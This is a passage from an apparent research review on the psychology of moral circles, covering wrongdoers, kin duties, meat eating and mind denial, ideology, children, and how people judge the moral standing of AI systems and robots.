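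Participants might have rated the mugger's standing lower just because they disliked him. In a separate experiment, 96 people read about a taxi driver who tortures stray cats and dogs, plays the guitar or delivers food to the needy. The differences in standing disappeared once the researchers controlled for how much participants liked him. But ratings of harmfulness and likeability correlated at −.90, so the analysis could barely separate their effects.

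The researchers then tried to vary conduct and likeability separately, using three versions of a man called David. This only partly worked, because participants still liked the harmful David least. They also liked the helpful but unlikeable David much less than the likeable one who did neither harm nor good (3.76 against 5.32 out of 7). But they gave these two almost exactly the same standing, so dislike alone doesn't seem to be enough to lower someone's standing.

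Participants also attributed less of a mind to wrongdoers. Moral typecasting, the theory that people sort others into agents and victims, predicts that a mugger will seem more capable of planning and self-control than a retail worker who has done nothing remarkable. Participants instead rated the mugger's agency at 3.35, the retail worker's at 5.06 and a charity volunteer's at 5.95. This counts against the theory as it applies to mental abilities, but typecasting experiments had mostly measured intention and blame, and people can believe that a mugger means to hurt others and also has poor self-control.

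Brock Bastian and two colleagues found something similar in 2013. The more serious the crime, from white-collar offences to child molestation, the less rational and emotionally warm participants thought the criminal was. Participants who thought he had less of these traits also favoured harsher punishment. People might deny that a criminal has these traits to feel better about punishing him, or they might infer from his crime that he lacks them. Khamitov and colleagues tested both explanations in their last experiment and concluded that inference was the main one.

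These results don't show that people place criminals wholly outside the moral circle. The mugger's score of 4.02 is almost exactly the middle of the scale. Murderers scored much lower on the Moral Expansiveness Scale, but murder is a worse crime, and that scale also measures respondents' sense of personal responsibility for others. Someone who feels no responsibility for a murderer may still think that prison guards would wrong him by beating him.

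The cigarette company's score also casts doubt on the measure. Participants who read nothing about the risk of its products gave it 4.96, higher than the mugger's score from a different sample. Hardly anyone thinks a company can suffer, or that harming it is wrong except for the harm to its owners, workers and customers. So the questions must partly measure something other than moral standing, perhaps whether the target has done anything to forfeit the protection others get.

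### Duties to family and friends

People can overlook faults in those close to them. In a 2003 experiment, participants were more willing to help a careless sibling than an acquaintance who was in danger through no fault of their own. People will also bear discomfort for their relatives. In a 2007 study by Madsen and colleagues, participants held a painful squat against a wall to earn money for a relative, and the longer they held it, the more they earned. They lasted longer when the money was for a parent or sibling than for a grandparent or cousin.

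*Re-examining the role of family relationships in structuring perceived helping obligations* (McManus, Mason and Young, 2021) studied what people think others owe their relatives. Its 611 American participants read short stories about everyday help. In one, Bella has a seat on a crowded subway train when an injured woman on crutches gets on. The woman is either a stranger or a sister whom Bella has not seen or spoken to in years. In other versions, both women get on and Bella can give her seat to only one.

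Participants first rated, from 0 to 100, how strongly Bella was obliged to help. They then learned what she did and rated how good she was, with 50 meaning neither good nor bad. Because they rated obligation first, their opinion of what she did could not influence that rating. The table shows the averages for the 203 people whose stories involved strangers and siblings.

| Rating | Stranger | Sibling |
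|---|---|---|
| Obligation to help when only this person needs it | 28.02 | 45.34 |
| Goodness of helping when only this person needs it | 83.85 | 81.07 |
| Goodness of helping this person instead of the other | 58.92 | 68.79 |

When only one person needed the seat, Bella earned slightly more credit for helping a stranger than for helping her sister, presumably because participants expected it less. When she had to choose between them, she earned less credit for helping the stranger. Her rating fell by about 25 points if she left her sister standing and by about 12 if she left the stranger standing. Participants who saw a bigger difference between her obligations to the two people also tended to see a bigger difference between the two choices, with correlations from .18 to .39 across the experiment's three groups. This relationship almost disappeared when only one person needed help.

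The findings help explain mixed feelings about people who devote themselves to strangers. McManus and colleagues cite a man in Larissa MacFarquhar's book *Strangers Drowning* who had devoted his life to caring for people with leprosy, and who stayed with them while his wife and infant were seriously ill elsewhere. Readers may admire his devotion and still think he should have gone to his family. But participants didn't condemn Bella for helping the stranger. Her score of 58.92 is still on the good side of the scale, and she was only giving up a seat.

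Genetic relatedness explains little of the difference in obligation to different relatives. In a second experiment, with 699 people, the researchers described cousins and siblings either as estranged or as best friends who had grown up in the same house, talked every couple of days and always helped each other. The average obligation was 44 for an estranged cousin, 52 for an estranged sibling, 71 for a close cousin and 75 for a close sibling. Closeness added about 23 to 26 points, while being a sibling rather than a cousin added only 5 to 8.

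However, "close" covers several things here. Best friends who always help each other have affection, a shared past and a history of favours, any of which could create a duty. If the favours matter most, the duty may come from reciprocity between two people, the same mechanism Yamagishi proposed to explain why people favour their own group.

Someone can have a stronger duty to one person than to another even if both have the same moral standing. Participants in these experiments had no tie to either woman on the train. If they thought that Bella's sister mattered more than the stranger, they should have expected every passenger to offer her a seat first. More plausibly, they thought that Bella in particular owed something to her sister, and that another passenger would owe the two women the same. The researchers didn't ask about other passengers, so the experiments cannot confirm this. But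 most people think about promises this way, as binding whoever makes them without making the recipient more important than anyone else.

### Different kinds of responsibility

If duties come from relationships, a person may have different duties to different beings, and so have no single moral circle. The anthropologist Alan Fiske's relational models theory distinguishes four basic kinds of relationship. In communal sharing, people treat what they have as common and help according to need, as many families do. In authority ranking, superiors owe protection and subordinates owe obedience. In equality matching, people return favours in kind, like neighbours who take turns babysitting. In market pricing, people owe each other a fair rate, as an employer and a worker do.

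*How Does Type of Moral Responsibility Affect the Extent of the Moral Circle?* (2025) applies this theory to the moral circle, the set of beings towards which a person feels moral responsibility, and relates the circle's extent to the kind of responsibility involved. For example, a shopkeeper with a brother, an old dog and a regular customer would nurse the brother or the dog without expecting anything back. She would not pay the customer's rent, but she would think it wrong to overcharge him. If a researcher asks whom she has a duty to look after, her circle includes the dog but not the customer. The customer is inside it if the researcher asks whom she must deal with fairly in business, a question that hardly makes sense for the dog.

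The Moral Expansiveness Scale stresses responsibility for others' welfare, so it comes closest to measuring communal sharing. Respondents who give foreign citizens a low score may therefore still think it wrong to cheat or injure them.

### Eating meat and denying minds

Most people eat meat, and most also dislike harming animals. Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian (2010), in *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status*, called this the meat paradox. They suggested that people resolve it by caring less about animals or by denying that animals can suffer. The idea draws on Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people feel uncomfortable when their behaviour conflicts with their beliefs, and may change their beliefs to remove the discomfort.

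The researchers gave participants either dried beef or dried nuts to eat. Participants then rated how much moral concern they owed to animals in general, and judged the moral status and mental states of a cow. Those who had eaten beef felt less obligation to animals and gave the cow a lower moral status. The effect on the cow's perceived capacity to suffer was only indirect. It appeared in a statistical analysis of how the ratings were related, which is weaker evidence than a direct difference between the groups.

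In the first study of *Don't Mind Meat?* (Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues, 2012), Australian students rated 32 animals, from gorillas to houseflies, on ten mental capacities, including pain, fear, memory and planning. They also said whether they would eat each animal. With eight vegetarians excluded, the animals students were more willing to eat were rated as having less mind (*r* = −.42). Students also thought it more wrong to eat animals they rated as having more mind (*r* = .80). As with other correlations between perceived mind and concern, either could influence the other.

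The second study changed only the animal's fate. Sixty-six meat-eating students saw photographs of a cow and a sheep standing in grass. They read that one would move to other paddocks to graze and that the other would go to an abattoir to be killed and butchered for supermarkets. They rated each animal on fifteen capacities from 1 to 7. The average rating was 4.30 for the grazing animal and 4.08 for the one going to slaughter (*p* = .002), although nothing in the descriptions suggested that their minds differed.

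The third study made the participants' own interest more immediate. Students first rated a cow or a sheep and then spent about twenty minutes on something unrelated. Next they were asked to take part in a study of consumer behaviour that might involve eating meat. Eight refused and left before anyone knew what they would be eating. The other 120 each wrote an essay on how beef or lamb gets from the farm to the supermarket, with a bowl of apples and a plate of roast meat in front of them. Half expected to eat the meat afterwards, and the other half apples. Before eating, they rated the animal they had written about.

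| Expected food | First animal | Second animal |
|---|---|---|
| Apples | 4.40 | 4.38 |
| Beef or lamb | 4.31 | 4.03 |

Ratings of the animal's mind fell significantly only among students who expected to eat meat. The evidence is weaker for a second prediction, that denying the animal's mind would make people feel better. Students whose ratings fell more reported slightly less negative emotion (*r* = −.19), but the two groups did not differ significantly in mood.

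People can also accept that an animal has a mind but ignore this when it is inconvenient. In their 2016 experiments, Piazza and Loughnan described pigs, tapirs and an invented animal as more or less intelligent, and measured the moral standing participants gave each. Higher intelligence raised the standing of the tapir and the invented animal but not of pigs, the only one of the three that Westerners commonly eat. Pigs are also the most familiar of the three, so participants may have had settled opinions that a short description could not change.

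### Other explanations and replications

A flaw in the second study by Bastian and colleagues is that participants always rated the animal going to slaughter last, so their ratings might have dropped simply because they were answering the same questions again. The researchers also gave the questionnaire to 57 vegetarians, whose ratings did not drop (5.06 for the grazing animal and 5.07 for the other). This makes a pure order effect less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the vegetarians were older on average, filled in the questionnaire near a vegetarian restaurant, and may have had their own reason to insist that an animal going to slaughter has a mind.

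Another possibility is that thinking of an animal as meat draws attention to its body and away from its mind, whether or not the judge wants to eat it. The third study is the best evidence against this. Everyone in it wrote about turning animals into meat and rated two animals, so neither the topic nor the order can explain why only one group's ratings fell.

However, the second and third studies are hard to reconcile on one point. In the second, participants saw less mind in animals after reading about their slaughter, even though they weren't expecting a meal. In the third, writing about meat production had no effect on students who expected to eat apples. Bastian and colleagues suggest that words such as "killed" and "butchered" were more confronting than the essay, and that students expecting an apple could feel they were not involved. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers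 offered them after seeing the results.

*Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food* (Jacobs, Wang and colleagues, 2024) repeated the first two studies with 959 American meat eaters. It was a registered report, so reviewers approved the plan before the researchers collected any data. The correlation between perceived mind and willingness to eat an animal was −.45, close to the original. The animal going to slaughter again got lower mind ratings (4.66 against 4.81), though the effect was a little smaller than before (*d* = 0.30, compared with 0.40). The replication kept the original order, with the slaughtered animal last, so order may still have affected the ratings. It did not include the third study, which is the best test of whether self-interest is the cause.

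The first study's correlation also depends on which animals researchers include. In a 2019 study that sampled mostly mammals and birds, Possidónio and colleagues found no link between an animal's perceived mind and people's willingness to eat it. A list that runs from gorillas to snails varies more in perceived mind, which makes a correlation easier to detect.

The replication also shows that a correlation across animals can be very different from one across people. When Jacobs and colleagues compared participants, those who credited animals with more mind were hardly less willing to eat them (*r* = −.06). Each person rated only eight randomly chosen animals, so noise may partly explain the weak correlation. But the result suggests that people mostly agree on which animals have more mind and which ones to eat, and that someone who thinks a little more highly of animals in general does not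 usually eat less meat.

### Interest as a cause of perceived mind

These experiments complicate the evidence that people care about beings because of their minds. If someone says he is willing to eat cows because they don't feel much, his belief about cows may be partly a result of eating them. Experiments that vary an animal's intelligence suggest that perceived mind can still affect concern, so the influence seems to run both ways.

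A single reminder or meal lowered ratings by only 0.15 to 0.28 points on a seven-point scale, whereas the gap between meat eaters and vegetarians in 2012 was 0.76 points even for the grazing animal. Some of that gap may exist because people who see more mind in animals become vegetarians. Some may also build up over many meals, which an hour-long experiment cannot test. Bastian and colleagues propose that people who repeatedly feel the conflict come to see food animals as having less mind, and eventually feel little conflict.

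Self-interest can also lead people to see more of a mind in another being. Nicholas Epley and colleagues argued in 2008 that people are more inclined to see minds in animals when they want company. This might be one reason people favor dogs so much over pigs, since a dog is more useful as a companion if it seems to understand and love its owner. Self-interest may lead an owner to overestimate his dog's feelings, just as it may lead a diner to underestimate a pig's.

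People can also see less mind in other humans for similar reasons. In 2006, Emanuele Castano and Roger Giner-Sorolla reported that participants attributed fewer distinctively human emotions to the victims of a mass killing when their own group was responsible for it. The killing was over, so these participants had nothing material to gain, but they had a reason to want it to seem less terrible.

Bastian and colleagues also expect that dealing with animals as goods every day may lead butchers, slaughterhouse workers and farmers to see them as relatively mindless. A survey could test this, but it would have to follow workers from before they started the job, because people who already see animals that way may be more willing to take it.

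## Differences between the people who judge

Most research on moral circles is about which features of a target raise or lower its moral standing, but people can also rate the same target very differently.

### Splitting a rating into parts

Jaeger and Wilks (2023), in *The relative importance of target and judge characteristics in shaping the moral circle*, compared the two influences in two studies with 836 people from the Netherlands, the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. They used variance component analysis, which treats each rating as a sum:

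rating = overall mean + target effect + judge effect + interaction + error

The target effect is how far a target's average rating lies above or below the overall mean. The judge effect is how generous a judge is across all targets. The interaction is how much higher or lower a judge rates a particular target than those two effects would predict. Error is whatever would change if the judge rated the same target again.

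For example, the imaginary respondents Ana and Ben both scored 45 on the Moral Expansiveness Scale, an average of 1.5 points across the 30 entities. If they were the only judges, the overall mean would be 1.5 and both judge effects would be zero. Leaving error aside, their ratings of the refugee and the cow break down like this.

| Judge and target | Overall mean | Target effect | Judge effect | Interaction | Rating |
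|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, refugee | 1.5 | +0.5 | 0 | +1.0 | 3 |
| Ben, refugee | 1.5 | +0.5 | 0 | −1.0 | 1 |
| Ana, cow | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Ben, cow | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | +1.5 | 3 |

Someone who knew each target's average rating and each judge's generosity would still be off by at least a point on all four ratings.

Real judges agree more than Ana and Ben do, but Jaeger and Wilks found that targets, judges and interactions each explained a substantial share of the variance. Interactions explained as much as either targets or judges alone. An earlier version of the paper, *A variance component analysis of the moral circle*, reports that the results differed little between the four countries.

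This makes it hard to produce one ranking of the cues that holds for everybody. If the three parts were equal and there were no error, the target alone would explain a third of the variance. A ranking based on averages may predict what a crowd will do, because individual differences partly cancel out, but it can still predict poorly what any one person will do.

However, a large interaction does not show why judges disagree. One person may care more about suffering and another more about intelligence, in which case no single ranking of cues fits both. Two people may also agree that suffering matters most but disagree about whether fish suffer. The same ranking would then fit both, although they would treat fish very differently. Someone might also rate fish highly just because she kept them as a child.

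The sizes of the parts also depend on the study. A list that includes both mothers and murderers will produce larger target effects than a list of farm animals. If each judge rates each target only once, researchers cannot separate the interaction from error.

### Liberals and conservatives

Political ideology could affect how wide a person's moral circle is and which beings they put first. Besides the study in which people divided moral units among 16 rings, Waytz and colleagues analysed questionnaires from thousands of visitors to a research website, who rated themselves from very liberal to very conservative. The table shows how their answers correlated with conservatism.

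| Measure | People | Correlation with conservatism |
|---|---|---|
| Love of family | about 3,360 | .07 |
| Love of friends | about 3,360 | −.07 |
| Love of all others | about 3,360 | −.20 |
| Valuing national security | about 13,000 | .46 |
| Valuing peace and equality for all | about 13,150 | −.41 |
| Identifying with one's community | about 14,200 | .07 |
| Identifying with one's country | about 14,200 | .28 |
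| Identifying with all humanity | about 14,200 | −.34 |

Liberals and conservatives differed clearly over the nation and the world, but hardly at all over family and friends. A correlation of .07 corresponds to about half of one percent of the variation between people. Participants had chosen to visit the website, and far more of them were liberal than conservative (2,619 to 398 in the study of love).

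Questions about national security resemble questions about politics, so some of these correlations may reflect policy views rather than moral concern. Waytz and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by having people watch animated dots. Conservatives were somewhat more likely to prefer dots that held together as a fixed shape over dots that moved more freely (correlations of .20 and .15 in two studies). The researchers take this as a sign that a general preference for tight structures contributes to narrower moral circles. But they had designed the animations for another purpose and saw their relevance only later, and a preference for certain patterns of dots is weak evidence about why some people think foreigners matter less.

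In the task with 100 moral units, the most liberal participants divided their units about equally between humans and nonhumans, while conservatives gave more to humans. When participants divided the units as they thought people ideally should, their answers hardly changed, so neither side seemed to think it was falling short of its own ideal.

The version with unlimited units is hard to interpret because participants' totals ranged from 10 to 10⁵³, and an ordinary correlation based on such numbers depends almost entirely on the few largest. This probably explains why politics had the same correlation of .04 with the overall total, the total for humans and the total for nonhumans. Waytz and colleagues found the same pattern after excluding the most extreme participant, but the next largest answer could then have determined the result. The shares that people gave to humans and nonhumans are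 more informative, and they did differ slightly with politics.

### The heat maps

Participants in the 100-unit study also saw a picture of the 16 rings and clicked on the ring that marked the extent of their moral circle. The instructions explained that each ring included everything inside it, so a person who clicked on ring 14, which covers all living things, was also including their own family. The researchers made separate heat maps of the clicks for liberals and conservatives, and the liberals' clicks clustered further out.

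Big Think's *The story behind the internet's most viral (and misunderstood) political meme* describes how the maps spread widely online in early 2025, during arguments over the closure of USAID, the American foreign aid agency. According to Dolan, right-wing commentators and the US Department of Homeland Security used them to claim that liberals care more about strangers and animals than about their friends and family. But the maps show how far people's concern extends, and someone whose concern extends to plants may still care most about her children. The paper's caption made this mistake easier to make by describing the maps as showing "highest moral allocation".

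Defenders of the claim can point instead to the 100-unit task, in which liberals did give a smaller share to humans. In *Against The Concept Of Telescopic Altruism* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander replies that, by the same reasoning, we would have to condemn anyone who is kind to a cousin. Every unit a parent gives a cousin is one their own child does not get, yet most parents are decent to both. He thinks people who are kind to distant groups are more likely to be kind to those nearby too.

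In *Ideological differences in moral concern reflect circle expansion, not inversion*, Law and colleagues tested the claim more directly and found that liberals put family and friends first, just as conservatives did. When participants had only 100 points to divide, liberals gave more than conservatives to plants and future generations, and slightly less to family and friends. Kyle Law told Dolan that ideology often explained only about 1% to 3% of the variation in concern for distant targets.

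In the free ratings, people who expressed more concern for out-groups tended to express more for relatives, which also fits Alexander's view. But some people choose higher numbers than others on any questionnaire, which would produce the same correlation. Supporting his view requires evidence about what people do for their families and for strangers.

### Nature before people

A person can have a wide moral circle without putting all humans ahead of everything else. Rottman, Crimston and Syropoulos (2021) found that some people grant human out-groups more moral worth than animals and ecosystems, while others rank nature higher. Anthropomorphism and dehumanization predicted who put nature first. This fits the evidence that people care more about beings whose minds they recognize, though people may also see human qualities in things because they already love them.

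Averages on the Moral Expansiveness Scale hide differences between individuals. In the scale's first sample, human out-groups scored higher than the environment on average, but concern for the two was almost unrelated, so how much someone cares about forests is a poor guide to how much they care about foreigners. Teaching people to value coral reefs might therefore raise their total scores without making them care more about refugees.

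### Differences between countries

Kirkland, Crimston and colleagues (2022), in *Moral Expansiveness Around the World*, gave the full scale to 6,665 people at universities in 36 countries. The average score was 45.93 out of 90, close to the 44.21 of the first American sample. Differences between countries accounted for only about 4% of the variance. Since the standard deviation was 13.20, a country's average typically differed from the overall average by about 2.6 points, while a person's score typically differed from their country's average by about 13. Romano and colleagues had also found, in their study of national favouritism, that individuals varied far more than nations did.

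The researchers expected moral circles to be smaller where social ties were weak and wealth was unequal. They measured trust by how strongly people agreed with one statement, "I completely trust most other people". They also asked people how large the gap was between the richest and poorest in the country, and whether its social fabric and leadership were breaking down.

Within countries, people who trusted others more had wider moral circles. People who saw a large wealth gap or a breakdown in the social fabric had narrower ones, while views of the country's leaders made no significant difference. All these associations were small. Each additional unit of trust, as the researchers scaled it, went with 0.88 more points out of 90. Women, older participants and people with less conservative economic views also scored slightly higher.

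None of these measures directly predicted differences between countries in the size of people's moral circles, and neither did actual income inequality, national wealth, general prosperity, democracy or the homicide rate. Kirkland and colleagues suggest that trust and other societal factors may influence moral circles, but most of their evidence concerns individuals who see the same society differently. A trusting student in Lima may have a wider circle than a suspicious classmate, but that doesn't mean Peruvians have wider circles than people in other countries. Caring about more beings may also make people more trusting, rather than trust widening their circles.

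Most participants in the study were young, averaging about 22 years old, and students in Lagos and Leuven may resemble each other more than older people in those cities do. The 4% figure could therefore be too low for whole populations.

A study of Chinese participants found an order of targets much like the American one. Family and close friends came first, followed by fellow citizens and respected groups, then out-groups and stigmatized people, with wrongdoers outside the boundary. According to *People Who Identify with All of Humanity Make Less of a Moral Distinction Between Close and Distant People*, participants who identified more with all humanity rated people in the two middle tiers higher, but did not rate family and friends significantly lower.

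### Dogs, pigs and children

If people learn their moral circles from the society around them, children's circles should differ from adults'. Matti Wilks, Lucius Caviola and colleagues tested this in 2021 by asking American adults and children aged five to nine to choose between saving one person and saving varying numbers of dogs or pigs. Adults tended to save the person even over 100 dogs or 100 pigs, while children tended to save two dogs or ten pigs over the person. Later studies found similar results in Poland and Spain.

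As a rough estimate from these choices, the typical child valued one human life less than two dogs or ten pigs, while the typical adult valued it more than a hundred of either. The difference is too large to be explained by a few children misunderstanding the task. It also fits other findings. When told that an animal people eat is intelligent, children were less likely than adults to ignore the information. On a children's version of the Moral Expansiveness Scale, children aged about four put more animals and fewer people at the centre than children aged about ten.

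Marshall, Wilks and colleagues (2025) argue in *When development constricts our moral circle* that moral circles often narrow as children grow up. This reverses the familiar view that children first care about their families and then learn through reason that strangers matter as much. They cite the findings on animals and two lines of research on duties to other people.

In one study, children aged five to ten heard about a child who had fallen or was hungry, and about a bystander who was the child's parent, friend or a stranger. Younger children in all five countries studied thought every bystander had to help. Older children in Germany and the United States thought only parents did. In the other study, American children aged five to nine and adults judged whether a bystander had to help someone who was nearby or far away. Younger children were more likely to say yes at either distance.

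Marshall and colleagues offer three possible explanations. Adults may give young children simple messages about helping everybody and only later expose them to narrower norms. Young children may not yet understand that time and money are limited, so helping one person can mean not helping another. They may also not fully grasp ideas such as kinship and distance, or why helping someone far away is difficult.

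### Whether children's circles really narrow

The evidence on strangers may be more about duties than moral standing. Older children often explained their answers by saying that people can choose what they want to do. A ten-year-old who says this may think the injured stranger matters as much as anyone, but expect less of bystanders. Marshall and colleagues define moral concern as a sense of obligation to help or protect, so by their definition the child's circle has narrowed. But they accept that other definitions might give other results, and mention the *Titanic*, whose crew put women and children into the lifeboats first at a time when American women could not vote.

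The narrowing also does not happen in every country. Older children in India and Japan generally still thought that friends and strangers had to help. In Uganda, older children were more likely to think so than younger ones. These differences suggest that culture plays a large part in the change, and that age alone does not make people care less about strangers.

Studies of children's behaviour have mixed results. In some studies, as children get older, they become more willing to donate stickers to strangers and to give up their own resources to correct an inequality between others, and more likely to support equal shares for out-groups. In others, they increasingly favour those close to them. Young children may say that everyone must help partly because they give up nothing by saying so. Marshall and colleagues consider the studies of behaviour too inconsistent to settle the question and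 base their argument on judgments.

The findings on animals are better evidence of narrowing. A child who saves two dogs has to let a person in the story die, so this choice cannot come from a general belief that everybody should help. Affection for dogs might explain some of it, but probably not the choice of ten pigs. But the difference between children and adults does not show which group is right, or that children reason about animals more carefully. Adults may have absorbed a prejudice, or learned something about human lives that a five-year-old does not know.

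### Whether circles have widened over history

Lecky and Singer claimed that whole societies have come to care about more beings over time, as individuals are commonly thought to do. Kirkland and colleagues treat this expansion as established. They write that hunter-gatherers probably cared only about their kin and tribe, and they cite the psychologist Steven Pinker's estimates that violent death fell fivefold with the change to agriculture, and by a factor of ten to fifty in Europe from the Middle Ages to the 20th century.

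These figures measure violence, which can fall for reasons other than moral concern. A medieval farmer might have killed a rival, while a modern farmer who hates his rival just as much leaves him alone for fear of prison. Evidence about early societies is also easy to misread. One of the works that Kirkland and colleagues cite as evidence of brutal warfare among hunter-gatherers describes a massacre in Early Neolithic central Europe, where people were already farming.

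Falling violence between humans is also weak evidence of how people treat animals. Many countries now have laws against animal cruelty, and many people include dolphins and dogs in their moral circles. But people also kill far more animals for food than in Lecky's time, and keep many of them in conditions that no 19th-century farm could have produced. Whether the circle seems to have widened to include animals could therefore depend on whether one looks at people's stated concern or at how they treat animals.

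Researchers can test some explanations for the supposed widening of moral circles over history by studying people alive today. Waytz and colleagues quote the political scientist Christian Welzel, who argues that as threats to survival fade, people become more tolerant and look beyond their in-group. If so, one might expect wider circles in safer and richer countries. In the 36-country study, neither wealth nor safety from homicide predicted wider circles. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because the participants were students and because prosperity, democracy and low crime tend to occur together, which makes their separate effects hard to detect.

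The research on children also bears on Singer's view that reason widens moral circles. If concern for distant beings depended on reasoning ability, five-year-olds should have the narrowest circles, but they seem to have wider ones than adults when it comes to animals. Singer could reply that children start with a sympathy they later lose, and that reason helps some adults recover it. To find out whether circles are widening now, researchers would need to ask successive generations the same questions. The Moral Expansiveness Scale dates only from 2016, so it cannot yet show a change over even one generation.

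## How people judge machines

It is hard to tell why someone cares about a chimpanzee, because it has a human-like body, strong feelings and a will of its own all at once. But engineers can build a robot with a human face that shows no emotion, or an affectionate chatbot with no body, and researchers can invent machines with any combination of features. Studies of machines can therefore isolate cues that usually occur together. These studies measure what people attribute to machines, not whether any machine feels anything.

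### Fourteen AI systems

In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) had 975 Americans rate 14 AI systems and 12 other entities. Each participant saw a random half of the 26, each presented with a name, a picture and a two-sentence description. The AI systems included ChatGPT, the companion chatbot Replika, the Roomba vacuum cleaner, Tesla's Full Self-Driving car, a humanoid robot called Sophia and a robotic puppy called Jennie. The other entities included a rock, a river, a corporation, an ant and an adult human.

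Participants answered two questions about each of four qualities on a scale from 0 to 100. Two of the qualities were agency and experience, the dimensions of perceived mind. The other two were moral agency, or how far the entity can do wrong, and moral patiency, or how far others can wrong it. For moral patiency, participants rated how morally wrong it would be to harm the entity and how much it deserved to be treated with moral concern.

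| Quality | Lowest of all 26 | Lowest AI | Highest AI | Adult human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Rock, 4.01 | Jennie, 21.85 | Cicero, 39.42 | 93.72 |
| Experience | Plate, 3.64 | Roomba, 4.86 | Jennie, 16.87 | 96.93 |
| Moral agency | Plate, 9.33 | Roomba, 23.20 | Tesla car, 54.58 | 94.28 |
| Moral patiency | Rock, 11.74 | Roomba, 18.41 | Jennie, 35.92 | 95.39 |

Participants rated all fourteen AI systems above a rock but below an ant, a river and a corporation as beings that can be wronged. In an earlier study that Ladak and colleagues cite, people placed AI and robots further from the centre of their moral circles than apple trees and murderers.

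Participants were more willing to think that machines could do wrong. They gave the Tesla about as much moral agency as a chimpanzee, and ChatGPT about as much as a cat, although they thought ChatGPT was no more able to feel than a rock. Perceived agency does not fully explain these ratings. Participants rated Cicero, a program that plays the strategy game Diplomacy, highest of the fourteen in agency but third from last in moral agency. The researchers suggest that people also consider how much damage a system could do, which is far less for a program that plays a board game than for a car that can kill someone.

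As with animals, perceived experience mattered more than perceived agency for moral patiency, the extent to which people thought an entity could be wronged. Among the AI systems, 10 more points of experience were associated with 4.3 more points of moral patiency, and 10 more points of agency with 2.0 more. Together, experience and agency explained only 18% of the variation in the AI systems' moral patiency. In an exploratory analysis, agency counted about twice as much towards moral patiency for AI systems as for the other entities. People may rely more on signs that machines think if they doubt that machines feel anything.

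The measure of moral patiency may partly reflect concern for others who would be harmed. The river scored high although participants thought it could hardly feel, perhaps because people and animals depend on it. Someone might also object to damaging a Tesla because that would harm its owner. Ladak and colleagues report that a further analysis made this explanation unlikely, but two questions cannot fully separate harm to a machine from harm to its owner.

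The four systems that scored highest on moral patiency were Jennie, Sophia, the Tesla and Spot, a four-legged industrial robot. All of them have bodies, but so does the Roomba, which came last. Jennie is also lifelike, shaped like a puppy and built for companionship, so we can't tell from its score which of these features people responded to.

### Changing one feature at a time

A conjoint experiment can separate the effects of such features. Researchers describe things as lists of features, set each feature at random, and have people choose between the descriptions. Companies use this method to find out, for example, how much phone buyers care about battery life compared with price.

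In *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024) tested how eleven features of "artificial beings" affected the moral judgments of 1,163 Americans. They defined the term broadly enough to include robots, computer programs and copies of human brains. Each participant saw two beings side by side, each described by seven of the features, and chose the one it would be more morally wrong to harm. Participants did this thirteen times, with new random levels of the features each time, for a total of 30,238 descriptions.

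Each feature is assigned at random, so beings that express a lot of emotion are no more likely than others to have a human-like body or to be cooperative. Suppose participants choose 38% of the beings that never act on moral judgments and 62% of those that do so to a great extent. The other features balance out across thousands of descriptions, so the difference of 24 percentage points is the effect of moral judgment, averaged over those features.

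The table shows the actual effects in percentage points. Each is a comparison with a being that does not have the feature at all.

| Feature | Somewhat | To a great extent |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgments | 11.3 | 23.7 |
| Expresses emotions | 10.1 | 22.1 |
| Recognizes emotions | 10.9 | 18.4 |
| Cooperates with humans | 9.9 | 17.6 |
| Tries to avoid damage | 6.7 | 12.2 |
| Communicates in human language | 7.0 | 11.3 |
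| Acts autonomously | 6.2 | 10.6 |
| Runs a complex program | 5.5 | 9.1 |

A human-like body added 15.9 points compared with no body, and a robot-like body added 6.6. Participants also favoured beings built for companionship by 8 to 12 points over those built for entertainment, business or scientific experiments.

The table omits intelligence because every being had at least some. Moving from "somewhat" to "to a great extent" added 8.4 points for intelligence, compared with 12.4 for moral judgment, 7.7 for cooperation and 4.4 for autonomy. So intelligence mattered more than its absence from the table might suggest.

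People's ratings of which features mattered to them only partly predicted these choices. In a preliminary study, participants rated cooperation the most important of 24 features, moral judgment second, language fourth and recognizing emotions eighth. In the experiment, recognizing emotions had a much larger effect than language did.

### Good conduct or signs of feeling

Four of the five strongest features were moral judgment, cooperation, expressing emotions, and recognizing emotions. Ladak and colleagues call these prosocial and suggest that people see AI as a threat, so they grant it moral consideration only if it seems to mean well. People would then be treating AI much as they treat dangerous animals and violent criminals, who lose moral standing because they are harmful.

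But expressing emotions is also the most direct sign in the list that a being can feel. The researchers described behaviour rather than feelings because some participants might think no machine could have feelings. The experiment therefore can't show that good conduct matters more than the capacity to feel. Someone who protects a robot that cries may believe it is sad, or may just find it friendly.

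Good conduct seemed to matter more for machines than for people. In Khamitov and colleagues' study, a charity volunteer's kindness did not significantly raise his standing. However, he had little room to rise, whereas most people initially rate machines near the bottom of the scale. Participants may also have taken "not at all" cooperative to mean hostile. If so, part of the effect is a penalty for bad conduct, which would match the results for humans more closely.

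Participants were much more likely to think it wrong to harm a machine that acts on its sense of right and wrong. This effect is harder to reconcile with moral typecasting, which predicts that such a machine should seem less vulnerable to being wronged.

The effect of a human-like body fits the evidence that people care more about animals that resemble them. The descriptions also covered emotions and other signs of a mind, so the researchers doubt that participants were just using the body to guess what the being could feel. Participants may have favoured a human-like appearance for its own sake, or seen a human-looking machine as closer to their own group.

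Like the choices between photographs of animals, these choices give only a ranking. They show what raises or lowers a machine's rank among machines, but not whether people would rank even the most favoured machine above an ant.

### Autonomy compared with sentience

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 2,702 Americans read about Corion, an invented artificial assistant that does calculations and searches for information. The researchers varied Corion's autonomy (its capacity to govern itself) and its sentience (its capacity to sense and feel).

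Participants read about different versions of a machine called Corion. When a cool breeze entered the room, the autonomous Corion turned itself on and decided to read about wind instead of doing sums. The sentient Corion felt intense pleasure and stayed content long afterwards. Other versions lacked these capacities. All participants then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime while its colleagues went home.

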